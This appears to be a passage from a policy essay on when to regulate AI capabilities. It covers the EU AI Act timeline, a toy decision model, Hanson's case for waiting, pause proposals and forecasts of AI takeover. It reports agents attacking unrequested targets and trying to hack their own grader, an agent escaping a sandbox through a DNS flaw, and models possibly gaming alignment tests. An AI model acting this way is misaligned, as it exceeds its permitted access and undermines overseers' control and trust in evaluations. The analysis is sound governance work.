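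The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) gives an example of an obsolete rule. The US Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes to it. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically, so Congress could have foreseen the problem.

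The EU AI Act shows how long one AI law can take. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's timeline.

| Date | Event | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for technical standards on high-risk AI | 2.1 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final law | 3.2 |
| February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions apply | 3.8 |
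| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses are due to apply | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products are due to apply | 7.3 |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and the Parliament and the member states added such a chapter during the negotiations over the final law. Its duties took effect less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, which is fairly quick for a law covering 27 countries, though the models had changed a great deal in the meantime. Some of the detail was still missing in October 2026, when the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models and was relying on a code of practice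 instead.

European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules much faster than they had written them. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for listed uses. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act over-regulates high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only bought itself time. People who think the rules are too weak could make a similar complaint. Delay is useful if someone uses the time to learn something or finish the missing standards.

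### Whether the law ever catches up

Aidan Meller, who presented Ai-Da in Geneva, went further than Marchant when he predicted that regulation was "never going to catch up". This is false of technology in general. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often begins late and then catches up. Companies put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made them cleaner. Tighter controls reduced estimated annual deaths from coal-fired power in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

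Parson's cases also show when regulators can catch up most easily. One such case is when people already understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. A new engine, for example, still emits familiar gases. Regulators can cope with less knowledge if a few competent organisations run the technology and can build in several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. They can also control research more easily than products already on the market. In the 1970s, biologists paused some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the risk, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

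Humanoid robots fit this pattern only in part. Engineers understand how a falling machine injures someone, so the law has a good chance of keeping up with the dangers of a robot's body. The language model inside is harder to regulate. Parson lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks, so lawmakers can easily restrict the wrong ones. He also warns that it is enough for the law to catch up later only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

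For technologies like these, Parson recommends adopting broader controls earlier and letting regulators tighten or loosen them as they learn. He would give technical agencies more power to adjust the rules, and he acknowledges that this takes some power away from elected bodies. Meller's pessimism is compatible with either this policy or relying on liability, which doesn't require listing the dangers in advance. The choice depends on why the law is slow. Officials should start sooner if they only need more time, but that won't help much if technology makes every rule obsolete before it takes effect.

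### A simple decision model

A small calculation with illustrative numbers can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose a capability may appear, and a government can either control it now or wait.

- *p* is the chance that the capability proves dangerous.
- *L* is the loss if it is dangerous and nobody controls it.
- *q* is the chance that the government learns of the danger in time to act.
- *c* is the cost of early control, including lost benefits.
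- *d* is the cost of late control.

If the government waits and the capability is dangerous, it either misses the danger and suffers *L*, or learns in time and pays *d*. The expected cost of waiting, *W*, is therefore:

W = p[(1 − q)L + qd]

Suppose *p* is 0.05, *L* is 1,000, *c* is 20 and *d* is 40. If *q* is 0.4, then W = 0.05 × (600 + 16) = 30.8. Early control is the better choice because *c* is less than W. Waiting becomes better once *q* rises above 0.625, meaning that the government would notice the danger in time in more than five cases out of eight.

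This assumes that early control always works. If it works with probability *e*, and a failure leaves the government where waiting would have left it, the expected loss from acting early is *c* + (1 − *e*)*W*. Acting early is then better than waiting only when *eW* is greater than *c*. With *e* at 0.6, *eW* is 18.48, which is less than the *c* of 20, so waiting is now better even though the danger hasn't changed.

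The next table shows how far each number can move before the answer changes, with the others held at their starting values (*q* = 0.4, *e* = 1).

| Variable | Early control wins if | What the two sides dispute |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | above 0.032 | Whether dangerous capabilities are likely at all |
| *L* | above 640 | Whether the worst outcome is a costly accident or a catastrophe |
| *q* | below 0.625 | Whether clear warnings will come in time |
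| *c* | below 30.8 | How much useful technology early rules would prevent |
| *d* | always | How entrenched AI will be by the time control starts |
| *e* | above 0.65 | Whether rules written now would prevent the harm |

The row for *d* is a little surprising, given how much Collingridge worried about the cost of late control. In this example, the expected loss from waiting would be 30 even if late control cost nothing, because most of the loss comes from learning too late to exercise any control. Entrenchment could still matter a great deal by making late control impossible, which would lower *q*.

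If, as Meller predicts, late control never arrives in time, *q* is zero and *W* rises to 50, which strengthens the case for acting early. Even then, early control is the better choice only if *e*, the chance that it works, is above 40 per cent. Someone who thinks the law is ineffective at every stage would put *e* lower than that and conclude that early rules are a waste of money.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats *q* as fixed, although early reporting duties might help a government learn, and restrictions might hinder learning if officials learn mainly by watching how people use AI. It includes only one country, so it can't account for developers moving abroad or other governments copying a good rule. It ignores how losses and benefits are distributed. And it treats a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 50, whereas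 a cautious society might accept a certain loss much larger than 50 to avoid a catastrophe.

### Robin Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University (not David Hanson, the roboticist who built Sophia), has argued for waiting. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarises a September 2019 interview in which he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He reasoned that people will know more about the problem later, and that resources spent on it now can't be used for anything else. He therefore thought acting now needed a compelling reason, and he hadn't heard one.

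In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson said he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and he doubted that people had to coordinate on anything big in advance. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, connects this to Hanson's view that AI progress is not "lumpy". If AI improves through many small steps rather than a few large ones, dangerous systems are unlikely to arrive without warning.

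In Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson also gives a probability of less than 1 per cent that a rapid AI takeoff ends the world. With *p* at 0.01 and *L* at 1,000, the expected loss from waiting is at most 10, so waiting is better than early control whatever *q* is. But 1,000 seems too small a loss for the end of the world. If *L* were 10,000 and *q* stayed at 0.4, the expected loss from waiting would be about 60, and early control, at 20, would again be better. A small probability therefore does not settle the question without an estimate of the loss. Hanson's figure also covers only one extreme scenario and leaves out lesser disasters.

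Hanson returned to the subject in June 2022, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*. He compared worries about AI with older worries about admitting too many immigrants or letting the next generation question tradition too freely. The comparison is a fair response to people who fear large social changes in general, but it is less convincing against a specific worry that has little to do with tradition, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

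Several other replies are possible:

- Hanson's timeline looks much too long. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and Bergal suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk. Given what language models can already do, a plan that assumes a century of preparation is hard to defend.
- A warning has to come early enough for the law to respond. The EU needed more than four years to get from a proposal to its first binding duties for general-purpose models. A clear sign of danger two years ahead would satisfy Hanson's prediction and still be too late for a law that took that long.
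- Some knowledge comes only from work that people do now. Tests for dangerous abilities don't improve unless somebody develops them.

In fairness to Hanson, he was mainly discussing how much effort to put into AI risk, and a rule that requires a short report takes much less effort than a large research programme. His argument is strongest against detailed rules for systems that don't exist yet. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* disagrees with almost all of the interview, but presents its response as a list of differing intuitions rather than a rebuttal. Much of this debate also seems to be a difference in intuitions, and neither side has a reliable way to measure *q*.

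### What formal work adds

Economists have studied similar choices for decades, especially in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action becomes more valuable when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. In the same way, when to regulate AI depends on how quickly people learn about the danger compared with how quickly it develops.

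The most recent work is about how fast AI should advance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) summarises a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, published the same year, about a regulator who doesn't know how evidence of a technology's dangers will arrive. A speed limit that changes as evidence comes in gives this regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This supports Parson's preference for adjustable rules and weakens the case for choosing once between full control and none.

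*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* concerns uncertainty about safety research. In its model, safety knowledge reduces the danger, but safety researchers need the same computing power that developers use to build more capable systems. A pause is worth more if safety research is productive during it. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the paper also allows that a later pause may be worth more than an earlier one, perhaps because researchers can learn more from advanced systems. This gives even someone who takes the danger seriously a reason to delay a pause. The reason applies less easily to disclosure rules, which let development continue.

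The paper also compares a ceiling on risk, which limits how dangerous a system may be but leaves its release date uncertain, with a deadline, which sets the date but leaves the risk uncertain. The EU faced a related choice when it postponed its high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to link their start to the readiness of the supporting standards, but lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but it may arrive before the standards are ready.

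### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule lets lawmakers act early without restricting anything immediately. They write the duties now, but the duties bind a developer only when a stated capability appears. For instance, a law might require strict security for any model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and have no effect on weaker models. The EU's compute threshold and the US cyber benchmark both work roughly like this.

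Such a rule removes much of the delay from *q*, because parliament finishes its debate before the danger appears. It also answers part of Hanson's complaint, because if he is right that dangerous systems are very far away, the rule imposes little burden beyond the testing. People who disagree about *p* can therefore support the same rule, provided they agree on what should trigger it.

Everything then depends on the tests. In the illustrative model, suppose that testing costs 2 and detects 80 per cent of dangerous capabilities, and that control applied after detection costs 20 and works. If a missed danger leaves the government where waiting would have left it, the expected cost is:

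2 + 0.05 × [(0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 616)] = 8.96

That is far below the 20 for controlling everything early and the 30.8 for waiting. If the tests detect only 40 per cent of dangerous capabilities, the figure rises to 20.88, slightly worse than early control. False alarms would raise both testing figures.

A model that gets too few attempts, or recognises the test, may pass when it should fail. That could be worse than no test if officials trust the result and stop looking for dangers. Suppose a missed capability reduces the chance of learning in time from 0.4 to zero. The tests would then need to detect about 65 per cent of dangerous capabilities to be better than immediate control, up from about 43 per cent. Lawmakers can limit this danger by still requiring incident reports for models that pass, and by letting the regulator reopen a case when new evidence appears.

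## The argument that controls are needed now

The case for controlling AI capabilities now has four premises:

1. Future AI systems may be able to cause severe or irreversible harm.
2. Competing developers will not restrain themselves enough to prevent it.
3. Legal controls on capability can reduce the danger.
4. If governments wait, they will lose the chance to apply those controls.

Advocates conclude that governments should adopt binding controls before anyone has seen the worst harm. That conclusion also requires a fifth premise, that the controls would do less harm than they prevent. In the decision model's terms, the first four premises cover the likelihood and size of the loss, the chance of learning in time, and the effectiveness of early control. Opponents mostly dispute the fifth, though they dispute the others too.

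### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which now has 31,810 signatories, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs would not have had to withdraw existing models or stop AI research in general. During the pause, they and outside experts would write safety rules that would make any compliant system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard to reach in six months, and the letter does not specify what should happen if the rules were not ready.

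Yoshua Bengio explained why he signed the letter in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but ChatGPT had greatly intensified commercial competition, and laws take time to pass. He mainly feared what people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences, would do with such tools and their successors. He did not think that GPT-4 would become autonomous. When asked whether six months was enough, he replied that efforts against climate change also look inadequate but are still worth making. The comparison is imperfect because emissions that a factory avoids this year are a lasting gain, whereas a lab can make up for a six-month delay by training faster afterwards.

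Stuart Russell, another signatory, argued in the *Observer* in April 2023 that nobody, including OpenAI, really knew how GPT-4 worked or whether it was pursuing goals of its own. His argument relied less on any particular misuse. He took the letter's basic idea to be that developers must show a system poses no undue risk before releasing it. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has argued for making that requirement permanent. He compares AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator has accepted evidence of their safety.

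The six months ended in September 2023 without a general pause, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) presented signatories' demands for regulation instead. In October 2025 the institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which now has more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The statement does not specify who would decide when these conditions are met.

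In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft international agreement that tried to turn this demand into a treaty. Besides limiting computing, it would set up an executive council led by the United States and China. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check that nobody was doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

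During 2026 similar demands came from inside the companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps.

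On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, calling for a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. OpenAI's proposal from the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | For at least six months |
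| Tegmark's approval rule | Releasing a powerful system | Until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially decades |
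| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve the next | For 60 to 90 days per model |
| OpenAI's thresholds, November 2026 | Moving past each level of capability | Until the developer shows that it has enough safeguards |

Only the pause letter and Amodei's waiting period specify a length of time. The other four proposals set conditions that developers might never meet. Some signatories of the Statement might welcome that, but others may have expected scientists to meet its condition within a few years.

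### Evidence of severe harm

The most recent evidence for the first premise concerns cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online messages private and prove who sent them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

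The announcement shows that AI models can help find flaws in cryptography that people now rely on. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Outsiders could study those attacks, but the companies are withholding the methods behind the December findings, so the public cannot judge how much computing power or skill a criminal would need to exploit the flaws.

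Some of the harm could be irreversible. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker who has recorded private traffic could read it once an attack becomes practical. Switching to new standards would protect later messages but not those already recorded.

A second kind of evidence comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at the AI start-up Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents chose targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task, and they tried to hack the system that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei also forecasts that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars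 in damage. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports a similar prediction, made in August by more than 100 companies, that organisations have only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of these companies sell security products, and Amodei admits that people have accused him of hype and of seeking rules that suit his company. Neither fact makes the predictions wrong, but the predictions are much weaker evidence than the attack.

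### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made the most alarming forecast of recent weeks. Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, warned in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 of a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things, and that one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

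Christiano has given several figures, which are easy to confuse:

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A takeover within three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible |
| A takeover within the next year | About 10 per cent | Not clear |
| A superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government exists within a year | 1 in 3 | Nobody slows down |

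The second figure is from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and the third is from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. The third is higher than the second because a system could have the ability to overthrow a government without using it. The first two are also compatible. A 10 per cent chance in the first year and a 50 per cent chance over three years imply an average of about 25 per cent in each of the last two years, since 0.9 × 0.745 × 0.745 ≈ 0.5. That fits his remark that much of the risk is "further out".

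The figures' consistency does not make them accurate. They are one well-informed person's judgements about something that has never happened, so nobody can check his record on similar events. Other informed people give very different estimates. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Robin Hanson put his own extreme scenario below 1 per cent. Some of the reporting also goes beyond what Christiano said. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well under one half.

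The first premise is only that severe harm *may* occur, which is hard to deny on the evidence of 2026. Judging whether the danger is large enough to justify an expensive restriction still depends mostly on forecasts.

### Whether the harms are too vague

Rodney Brooks complained in 2017 that he had heard only "we must control it" from advocates of control. The same complaint partly applies to the pause letter, which warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" and mentions propaganda, lost jobs and non-human minds that might replace people. These dangers call for different rules. Propaganda did not require a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause on training more powerful models would not have addressed much of that problem.

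Advocates can now point to more specific harms, such as flaws in cryptography and attacks on named companies, and even the takeover Christiano describes has a fairly clear meaning. How today's systems could lead to a takeover is less clear. Cotra (2026), who takes the danger seriously, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on companies' alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to game them.

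Russell would reply that the uncertainty counts against the developer. A drug company cannot sell a pill just because critics have failed to say exactly how it might hurt someone. The analogy is persuasive up to a point, but AI regulators, unlike drug regulators, mostly do not know which trials to require. If nobody can specify what evidence would be enough, a developer could do everything possible and still fail. That is a good reason to avoid long prohibitions justified only by general unease, but a poor reason to oppose incident reports or Amodei's embedded evaluators, which would make the danger easier to describe.

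### Why a developer might not stop alone

*Pacing the Frontier* supports the second premise with firsthand testimony. Its signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Bengio made a similar point in 2023, writing that the less cautious companies had gained an advantage.

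An example with made-up numbers shows how this pressure works. Two companies must each decide whether to pause. Both lose 10 if either has a serious accident. The chance of such an accident is 5 per cent if both pause, 12 per cent if only one does, and 20 per cent if neither does. If only one pauses, it loses 2 and the other gains 2 from its lead. The table gives the expected result for one of the companies.

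| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| Company continues | +0.8 | −2.0 |

Continuing is better for the company whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both continue and each get −2.0, although both would prefer the −0.5 from pausing together. A fine of 1.5 for continuing would make pausing the better choice in either case.

The result depends on how much the company expects to lose in an accident. If it would lose 30 instead of 10, pausing is better even without a fine, and even if the rival continues (−5.6 against −6.0). A company that expects a large enough loss will therefore pause voluntarily. But a company counts mainly its own losses, and everyone else may lose far more in the same accident. Voluntary pauses are likely to be too rare and too short from society's point of view, even if every executive is sincere.

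### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI did stop on its own in September 2026, halting training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The company later said the halt came "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months; the first followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). The models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach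 outside services, and OpenAI moved its training to offline environments.

OpenAI's halt shows that a leading developer may stop. It also shows that stopping can be useful, since OpenAI used the pause to correct a specific fault.

OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence that a general pause would hold. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what had to change and whether the change was good enough, whereas a general pause would have to bind companies that disagree about the danger. Only days before OpenAI slowed down earlier in the summer, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September, Cotra writes, both companies had reported slowing some of their training, but each had set its own conditions for doing so.

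A rival also gains little in 11 days. The six months that the pause letter asked for would have been about 16 times as long, and the reward for cheating would have grown over that time. OpenAI did not have to check whether a competitor was training in secret, which would be among the hardest parts of a general pause. It could also fix its problem by cutting off internet access. Nobody knows of a comparable fix that would make superintelligence safe, so a general pause might have no obvious end.

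Anthropic's actions roughly show how far voluntary restraint goes. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. It has also adopted a waiting period before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this voluntary wait is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei, the chief executive, wants the law to require. Competition is the natural explanation for the gap, though the company may regard the shorter wait as a trial.

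These examples support the second premise as stated above, that developers will not restrain themselves *enough*. Government pressure could change that, but Condon quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### How a limit could reduce the danger

Slowing down reduces risk only if somebody makes good use of the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 pause would not have met this condition, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, and he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,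 Part 2*, adds that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, unlike a roll of dice with fixed odds.

Others who want a slowdown think a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly if China refused. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Patel, Christiano would have companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under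 control. The three men agree that more time would help, but they disagree widely about how much, which a law would have to specify.

The cryptography findings raise a different objection. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The main remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography, not to limit AI, and both companies have moved up their own replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. Defenders would have had less warning if the companies had never tested their models on cryptography.

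Advocates of control can accept all of this. Goldwasser's point is about research that finds weaknesses, and a rule could protect such testing while delaying the release of a model that would help anyone exploit those weaknesses. The companies are already doing something similar. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. These measures are voluntary, so a competitor that makes the same discovery need not copy them. It is also unclear whether any law could bind competitors in every country, which is a serious difficulty.

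The findings also show that the stage at which a control applies matters. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased, and the agent that escaped OpenAI's sandbox was still in training. Tegmark's approval rule would not have stopped either, because it applies only when a company wants to release a product. Amodei's embedded evaluators would at least work inside the companies, and their job would include checking how models are trained.

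### Measuring the limit

A limit on capability also needs a measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, find the geometric mean of those probabilities and divide 1 by the result:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product of these probabilities is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

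Constantin reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Researchers can calculate it automatically on almost any text, which is a practical advantage over tests of specific skills. But companies could compare their scores only if they used the same text and counted tokens in the same way. A score for general prediction also would not show whether a model can break a cipher or is inclined to escape from a sandbox. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real worry but much harder to express as a number. Its proposal is unfinished by Brooks's test that a law should identify who must do what differently, because it does not yet specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

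### Whether waiting forfeits the chance

The fourth premise has changed most since 2023. Bengio relied mainly on the pacing problem at the time. In 2026, Amodei argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. If that continues, AI would change much more during a year's delay in lawmaking than it did before.

Scher and colleagues make the more practical argument that governments could lose the ability to check a limit before they agree to adopt one. Their proposed agreement relies on inspectors being able to count the thousands of expensive, specialised chips needed to train a leading model. Inspection would become harder if there were more chips in more places, fewer bottlenecks in the supply chain, or better algorithms.

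The campaign's history counts against this premise. In March 2023, the signatories of the pause letter wrote that the time to limit the most advanced efforts was "now". More than three and a half years later, many of them still think that controls could work, so waiting has not yet made it too late. If Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, the delay even had an advantage.

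Advocates might reply that avoiding harm once does not show that the risk was small. A better reply is that the letter asked for more than a pause. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, auditing and public money for safety research. Governments could have started on all of these in 2023 without stopping any training runs, and some did. Yet in July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. Such institutions take years to build, so nobody can build them during an emergency. The fourth premise is therefore convincing for the means of control, such as inspectors and secure ways to monitor chips, but less so for an immediate halt, whose value depends on what researchers could learn during it.

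### Present harm and future harm

Some critics of the pause letter wanted more regulation, but of different things. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whose paper on the dangers of large language models is the first in the letter's list of references, objected in 2023 that the letter drew attention to hypothetical future minds and away from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They worried that legislators have limited time, and that companies are more comfortable discussing a distant catastrophe than their current conduct.

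Bengio shares much of this concern. He wrote that damage to people alive today "should not be put aside", because it is much more tangible. His examples were discrimination and autonomous drones that can kill. He would weigh every risk, near or distant, by its size and probability. The letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI and for ways to label artificial text and images, which would both help with present problems.

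But individual signatories can care about both kinds of harm while legislators neglect one. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, while its duties for the most powerful models have stayed in force. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027 will therefore have less protection than lawmakers had planned. This could suggest neglect, but the official reasons for the delay were practical, and there is no sign that fear of superintelligence caused it.

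The two aims compete most clearly when a control serves only one of them. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have helped someone whom a weaker system had already treated unfairly, and a ban on biased hiring software would not stop an agent from escaping its sandbox. Other measures serve both aims. For example, a duty to report serious incidents could cover both a wrongly rejected applicant and an escaped agent, if legislators define "serious" broadly enough.

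## The argument that controls would limit beneficial development

Advocates of early control have to show that their rules would do less harm than they prevent. Ben Goertzel, who built Desdemona and stood beside Grace in Geneva, disputed this a few months before the press conference. He opposed the pause letter in an opinion article for Fox News and at greater length in an essay, *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023). Together they are the fullest case against a pause by any maker on the podium. It has five premises:

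1. Language models are limited, so the threats they pose are limited too.
2. The predicted harms are vague, while the benefits of AI are concrete.
3. Society can adapt only to technology that people are using.
4. Nobody could enforce a halt everywhere, so whoever obeyed it would fall behind.
5. People should work out how to govern AI while they build it, in the open.

Goertzel had a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to check his premises but not to dismiss them. He leads SingularityNET, which runs a decentralised AI platform, and was developing a rival route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that combines language models with logic and other methods.

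### What language models could not do

In the Fox News article, Goertzel wrote that language models could not tell truth from invention, had little creativity and could not "effectively construct lengthy reasoning chains". He thought the first fault could be fixed, but that fixing the other two would probably require a different architecture. In the longer essay, he wrote that a model trained only on music up to 1900 would never invent jazz. He was almost certain that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still be unable to make large creative leaps beyond their training data.

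He was wrong about reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). A day later the proof was also in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One bad step can ruin a long proof, so these results are a strict test of sustained reasoning. The models could not have copied the answers, because nobody had written them down.

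Goertzel could reply that today's systems are more than the text predictors he described, since developers now train them to reason at length and give them tools. His claim about jazz also remains untested, since it concerned a musical genre rather than a theorem. But he used the limits of language models to argue that pausing them would not pause AGI. The letter covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its architecture, so a long enough halt could have delayed the systems that produced the proofs.

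The proofs raise the benefits Goertzel wanted to protect, since a system that can solve old problems in mathematics may also help with medicine or energy. They also raise the possible losses. In the illustrative decision model, suppose stronger AI doubles the losses from an uncontrolled danger, from late control and from early control. The loss from waiting then rises from 30.8 to 61.6, and the loss from early control rises from 20 to 40. Early control is still the better choice, by the same ratio. Greater power favours neither side unless it raises benefits and losses in different proportions, or changes the chance that the system is dangerous.

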